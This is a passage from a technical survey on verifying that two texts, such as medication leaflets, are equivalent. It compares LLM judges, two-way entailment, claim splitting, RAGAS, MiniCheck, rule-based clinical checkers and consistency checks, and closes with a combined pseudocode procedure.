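Worked examples in a judge prompt need checking too. The prompt in *FactCorrector* (2026) requires reasoning before the verdict, and its examples correctly treat "10 AM" and "10 in the morning" as the same. But they also treat "A cat is lying on a mat" as equivalent to "The cat is sleeping on the mat", although a cat can lie down without sleeping.

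### Swimm's equivalence checker

Swimm's *The LLM Said It Found a Match. It Was Lying* is a software company's account of building an equivalence checker with GPT-4.1, not a controlled study. Swimm ran 39 test pairs of software specifications three times each. When asked directly whether the two specifications were equivalent, the model answered correctly in 114 of the 117 runs. In all three failures, one long specification had a requirement that the other lacked.

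Swimm then had the model list the requirements in each text and look for each one in the other. Only 54 runs passed. The model now treated debatable details, such as the name of an input file, as real differences. In one case it copied a requirement from one specification and reported finding it in the other, where it did not exist.

To solve this, Swimm required the model to give evidence before its verdict. For each requirement, the model had to give the number of the matching requirement, the matching statement and a category such as "different values". Swimm reports that the invented matches stopped, but it gives no pass rate for the final version. A program could enforce this rule by searching the other text for the quoted statement.

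Requiring evidence can also reduce false alarms. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, numbering the source's sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint cut a judge's false complaints by about a seventh.

### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model is usually a small classifier that estimates the probability that one text follows from another. To test equivalence, a user can run it from the reference r to the candidate c and back, then keep the lower result:

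score = min{P(r ⇒ c), P(c ⇒ r)}.

Suppose a candidate leaves out the dose. The model might give 0.98 for the step from reference to candidate and 0.05 for the step from candidate to reference. With a threshold of 0.5, the candidate would fail on the minimum (0.05) but pass on the mean (0.515). *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) uses the higher value, which would be 0.98 here. That is reasonable for its purpose of checking whether an explanation is compatible with a known meaning, but it would let omissions through.

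Entailment models raise false alarms when two texts differ in length or form. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, paired the shortest and longest correct answers to 1,000 questions, and an entailment model gave the pairs an average score of 0.29. Some of those low scores are fair because longer answers often add facts. For example, one short answer is "Charles Darwin", and the longer one adds that he published the book in 1859. But the model also gave an average score of 0.27 to pairs like "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris", which are equivalent as answers to the same question.

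As an alternative, Hoche and colleagues trained a text encoder on right and wrong answers to the same questions. Training lowered the average similarity between answers that differed only in the key fact from 0.91 to 0.45, while the short and long correct answers scored 0.80. The test pairs came from the same kind of data as the training set, so the gap may be smaller on leaflets.

Shared wording can also cause false acceptances. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) found that an entailment model often gave high probabilities to badly formed statements because their words appeared in the text. The model also tended to treat anticipated events as if they had happened. Running the model in both directions does not remove such errors, because the two texts share words either way.

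A prompted LLM can do the same test, but the prompt's wording may let some changes through. The prompt in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) requires each query to entail the other, but allows new information that is important and doesn't contradict the original. An added condition could pass under that exception. An LLM can also miss the entailment between identical statements, as one did in 1 of 180 pairs in *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025).

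A small entailment model can match a much larger LLM judge when the text stays close to its source. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a small model of this kind found 92.7% of errors, compared with 91.5% for an LLM judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But on summaries that paraphrased their source, its balanced accuracy was 0.522, barely better than guessing. This check therefore suits a lightly edited leaflet better than a rewritten one.

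### RAGAS and MiniCheck

Splitting a text into single claims lets a judge check them one at a time. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, designed the RAGAS method for answers based on retrieved documents. One prompt has an LLM turn each sentence of the answer into short statements. A second prompt has it decide whether the documents support each statement, with a brief explanation before the verdict. If V of the S statements have support, the score is

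F = V ÷ S.

Es and colleagues tested this on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. In 95% of pairs, the method picked the answer that people considered more faithful, compared with 72% for a simple score from 0 to 10. The two answers in each pair differed a lot, because ChatGPT had written one of them without seeing the page.

This score checks only the claims in the answer, so a leaflet that omits "unless they have kidney disease" could lose no points. A user can fix that by also checking the reference's claims against the answer. The averaging is a more serious problem because it still dilutes a single error.

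*MiniCheck* (2024) checks claims with a much smaller model instead of an LLM. To create training data, GPT-4 wrote documents in which each fact in a claim could be inferred only by combining two sentences. Removing one of those sentences usually left the claim unsupported, so the small model had to learn to check every fact. With 770 million parameters, it reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on human-labelled claims, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4.

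Splitting those claims further made little difference. A claim passed only if every part had support. GPT-4's accuracy rose by 0.3 points while its cost doubled to $212, and MiniCheck's accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Most of the claims were single sentences with two to four facts, so there was little to gain from splitting them. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) also notes that splitting does not consistently improve verification across text lengths and models.

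### One verdict per claim, and a veto

Splitting the judgment into separate verdicts helps more on whole documents. When Fox and colleagues removed a fact from a clinical note, a judge with a plain prompt ranked the flawed note below the intact one in 57% of pairs. Adding a list of the transcript's facts to the prompt raised this to 63%. The rate reached 79% when the judge gave a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list.

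The result was reversed for added or altered facts. The method with separate verdicts ranked only about 66% of those pairs correctly, compared with 94% for the best judge that scored the note as a whole. An added fact is not on the transcript's list. An altered fact may pass if the judge only checks whether it is present, since a note with the wrong dose still mentions the drug. To compare two leaflets, a judge would need to take claims from both texts and check that their values agree.

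How the verdicts are combined affects how many flawed notes are caught. Intact notes covered 95.3% of the facts on average and notes with an omission covered 92.9%, so a threshold on coverage can barely separate them. Fox and colleagues therefore tried a veto that flags any note missing a fact graded critical. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the veto caught 20.6% of the flawed notes, while a threshold on the average caught 7.6%. They devised the veto after seeing the results, but it caught 27.8% of the omissions in pairs they had not used to devise it.

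A veto has to be selective to avoid flagging too many intact notes. When the rule also covered facts of moderate importance, it caught 59.0% of the flawed notes but flagged 35.7% of the intact ones. A cruder method that flagged a note if any fact was not fully covered flagged 98.7% of the intact notes. The grading of importance is also uncertain. In a blind review of ten facts that had triggered flags, a physician called only one critical, although all ten were clinically relevant.

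Splitting can also change the meaning. A manual check in *VetScore* (2026) found problems in 11 of 120 split segments, including 5 where the meaning had shifted slightly. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) warns that splitting can remove context, and proposes scoring the evidence against the full claim again. For example, splitting the dosing advice could produce the claim "Patients over 65 should take the drug", which is wrong for patients with kidney disease because it leaves out the exception.

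Splitting a claim too little can also cause errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a model that approved multi-part claims when the evidence supported only part of them. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped when every part had its own matching evidence, but could be useless or harmful when the evidence was coarse or the verdicts on the parts were unreliable.

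### A clinical fact-checker without an LLM judge

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, December 2025) describes a checker that uses fixed rules instead of an LLM to compare LLM-written hospital summaries with patients' records. A program turns both into claims with four parts: a clinical item, an attribute, a value and a time. A text encoder pairs each summary claim with the closest claim in the record, and the program then applies six rules.

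| Rule | What it flags | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | One text asserts what the other denies | "No evidence of pneumonia" and "treated for pneumonia" |
| Number | The value or unit differs | Creatinine of 1.2 and 2.1 mg/dL |
| Time | The order of events differs | Fever ended before discharge, or lasted until discharge |
| Implication | An expected consequence is missing | Pneumonia with no antibiotics |
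| Exclusivity | Two states cannot occur together | On a breathing tube, and breathing room air unaided |
| Presence | The summary omits an important event | Antibiotics appear only in the record |

The encoder only chooses which claims to compare, so its weakness with numbers does little harm here. It can pair a "5 mg" claim with a "50 mg" claim because the sentences look alike, but the number rule then rejects the pair.

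Zeba and colleagues tested the checker on 3,786 claims from 104 summaries. For supported claims, its precision was 0.89 and its recall 0.82. Their figures imply these counts:

| | Record supports the claim | Record does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker passes it** | 2,340 | 288 |
| **Checker rejects it** | 502 | 656 |

The checker thus passed 31% of the unsupported claims and rejected 18% of the supported ones. Its precision makes it look better than these error rates do because three-quarters of the claims were supported, so a checker that passed every claim would have had a precision of 0.75.

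Removing the negation rule lowered precision by 8.8 points, and removing the number rule lowered it by about 14 points, to 0.75. This suggests that both rules matter, but the size of the effect is hard to trust because recall also fell, to 0.71 without the negation rule and 0.66 without the number rule. If each rule can only reject claims, removing one should not make the checker reject more true claims.

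The test also provides little evidence about near-identical texts, because it compares summaries with records and does not use minimal pairs or test LLM judges. Two clinicians helped validate the extracted claims, which would add to the cost of using the method elsewhere. The number rule, taken literally, would reject numbers that had been correctly converted to other units.

A check can also combine a program with an LLM judge, as in the maths tests described earlier. In *Beyond Scalars* (2026), a program grades answers first, and Llama-3-70B grades only those that don't match or that the program can't read. People agreed with more than 95% of Llama's verdicts in a sample of 100. This order suits short answers, where a match is enough to show that the answer is correct. Matching numbers are much weaker evidence that a leaflet is correct, because the "not" or the exception may have changed.

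### A second judge

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two judges accepts 20% of changed pairs and rejects 3% of the others, and a pair passes only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, false acceptances fall to 4% and false alarms rise to about 6%. If they make exactly the same errors, using both costs more and changes neither rate.

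In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), judges from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all agreed on 95.0% of 238 samples, though they may have shared some mistakes. By contrast, the two judges of maths paraphrases described earlier agreed only slightly more than chance. When Fox and colleagues reran two of their judge designs with a Gemini model, it showed the same weakness as their main judge. It correctly ranked 95–96% of pairs with added or altered facts but only 55–68% of pairs with omissions, so it would be a poor safeguard against a deleted exception.

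Asking one judge eight times and combining the answers improved the ranking of added or altered facts by 3 to 8 percentage points.

Users often combine several checks. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) keeps a reworded question only if its LLM judges, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini, confirm that the meaning is the same and a small model finds entailment in both directions. This filter is sensible for building a dataset, where a false alarm means discarding one question. False alarms would create more work if a pharmacist had to read every rejected leaflet.

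### Asking both "same?" and "different?"

Hwang, Lee and colleagues asked 14 judges opposite versions of the same question, such as whether a text is toxic and whether it is non-toxic (*When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, January 2026). A consistent judge answers yes to one and no to the other. The tasks covered truthfulness, toxicity, grammar and whether a response gives usable help towards a prohibited goal.

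| Judge | Inconsistent answers, average of four tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | 5.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.3% |

The averages don't show how much inconsistency varied between tasks. Qwen 2.5 14B was inconsistent on 70.9% of the toxicity questions but only 4.3% of the grammar questions. Llama models tended to answer yes to both versions, while OpenAI's models tended to answer no.

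The same method could expose unstable verdicts on two leaflets by asking the judge both "Do these texts give every patient the same instructions?" and "Do these texts give any patient different instructions?" Both questions are limited to instructions because a judge could truthfully call two texts the same in meaning and different in style.

| "Same?" | "Different?" | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Accept, if the other checks agree |
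| No | Yes | Reject |
| Yes | Yes | Send to a person |
| No | No | Send to a person |

Hwang and colleagues did not test pairs of texts, so it is unclear how many false acceptances this check would prevent. It can't catch a judge that is consistently wrong. If the judge misses the extra zero in "50 mg", it will answer yes to "same?" and no to "different?", and those answers are consistent with each other.

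### What each check adds

No one appears to have compared all these checks on the same pairs, so the table gives the likely direction of each effect, not its size.

| Check | False acceptances it could prevent | False alarms it could add | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing details | Changes that the judge overlooks | Trivial differences | A longer answer |
| Two-way entailment | Contradictions and omissions | Heavily reworded texts | Two runs of a small model |
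| Splitting into claims | Single errors in long texts | Claims that the model splits differently in each text | Splitting both texts and checking each claim |
| Number and negation rules | Changed values and inserted negations | Unfamiliar units or wording | Very little computing, but a lot of work on the rules |
| Second judge | Errors that only the first judge makes | The second judge's own false alarms | At least one more call |
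| Opposite question | Unstable "same" verdicts | Harmless pairs that go to a person | One more call |

### A combined procedure

In the following procedure, a program checks quantities and an LLM judge checks wording that the program cannot settle. Any confirmed mismatch in a critical detail overrides the overall score.

```
compare(reference, candidate):
    R = claims in reference, with their conditions attached
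    C = claims in candidate, with their conditions attached
    pairs, unmatched = align(R, C)
    suspects = unmatched
    uncertain = false

    for each pair (r, c):
        for each quantity in r or c:
            find the value with the same role in the other claim
            convert both values to the same unit
            if either value is missing or unclear:
                add (r, c) to suspects
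            else if the difference exceeds the tolerance:
                return DIFFERENT
        if polarity or conditions seem to differ:
            add (r, c) to suspects

    for each suspect:
        ask the judge to quote the relevant words in both texts
        ask whether any reader would act differently
        if a quotation is false or the answer is unsure:
            uncertain = true
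        else if the answer is yes:
            return DIFFERENT

    if uncertain: return ASK A PERSON

    score = overall similarity score from the judge
    same = answer to "same instructions?"
    different = answer to "different instructions?"
    if same = no and different = yes: return DIFFERENT
    if score >= threshold and same = yes and different = no:
        return EQUIVALENT
    return ASK A PERSON
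```

Here, polarity means whether a claim asserts or denies something. The tolerance for a dose is zero. If every step works, the dosing texts give these results:

| Candidate | What the program finds | What the judge adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "50 mg" | 50 mg is not 5 mg | Nothing; the program has already rejected it | Different |
| "should not take" | Polarity differs | Patients without kidney disease would act differently | Different |
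| "only if they have kidney disease" | Conditions differ | Patients without kidney disease would act differently | Different |
| "0.005 g" | Equal to 5 mg | Consistent answers to the final questions | Equivalent |
| "People older than 65 should get…" | Quantities match, but "except" replaces "unless" | No patient would act differently | Equivalent |

The "50 mg" text fails even if a judge would have given it 95 out of 100, because the procedure stops before overall scoring.

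For suspect claims, the judge should see each pair without the rest of the leaflet. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, showing a judge only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of its ability to find errors, while placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered that ability by 2 to 5 points. The claims still need their conditions, or the judge can't tell who should take the drug.

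### Where simple rules fail

The program's rules need more than a list of numbers and negative words.

| Reference | Candidate | Simple rule | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "unless they have kidney disease" | "except those with kidney disease" | Compare the linking words | False alarm |
| "5 mg" | "0.005 g" | Compare the numbers as written | False alarm |
| "5 mg" | "fifty milligrams" | Compare only digits, and skip missing values | False acceptance |
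| "should take the drug" | "should not skip the drug" | Look for "not" | False alarm |
| "Patients without kidney disease should take it" | "Patients with kidney disease should not take it" | Count negative words | False acceptance |

The first three have fairly simple fixes. The program can treat "unless" and "except" as markers of an exception, convert units, and turn number words into digits. It should still check what the exception covers before accepting "except" in place of "unless".

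Negation is harder to check. Adding "skip" to the list of negative words would let the program cancel the two negations in "should not skip", but that rule fails on phrases like "not uncommon". In the last row, both sentences have one negative word, but the first says healthy patients should take the drug and the second says patients with kidney disease should not. The program has to identify what each negation applies to or leave the decision to the judge.

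The procedure as a whole is untested, and an early mistake can make it miss a change. If the splitting step drops the exception from both texts, the program can't detect that "unless" has become "only if", and only the final questions could still catch the change.

Strict checks might also send too many cases for human review. Clinicians who checked the claims extracted by Zeba and colleagues' program found that 91.5% matched exactly. If a leaflet had 20 claims and errors were independent, the program would have about a 17% chance (0.915²⁰) of extracting them all exactly. Not every extraction error would trigger a review, but a hospital might have to limit the strict checks to doses, negations and exceptions to keep the number of reviews manageable.
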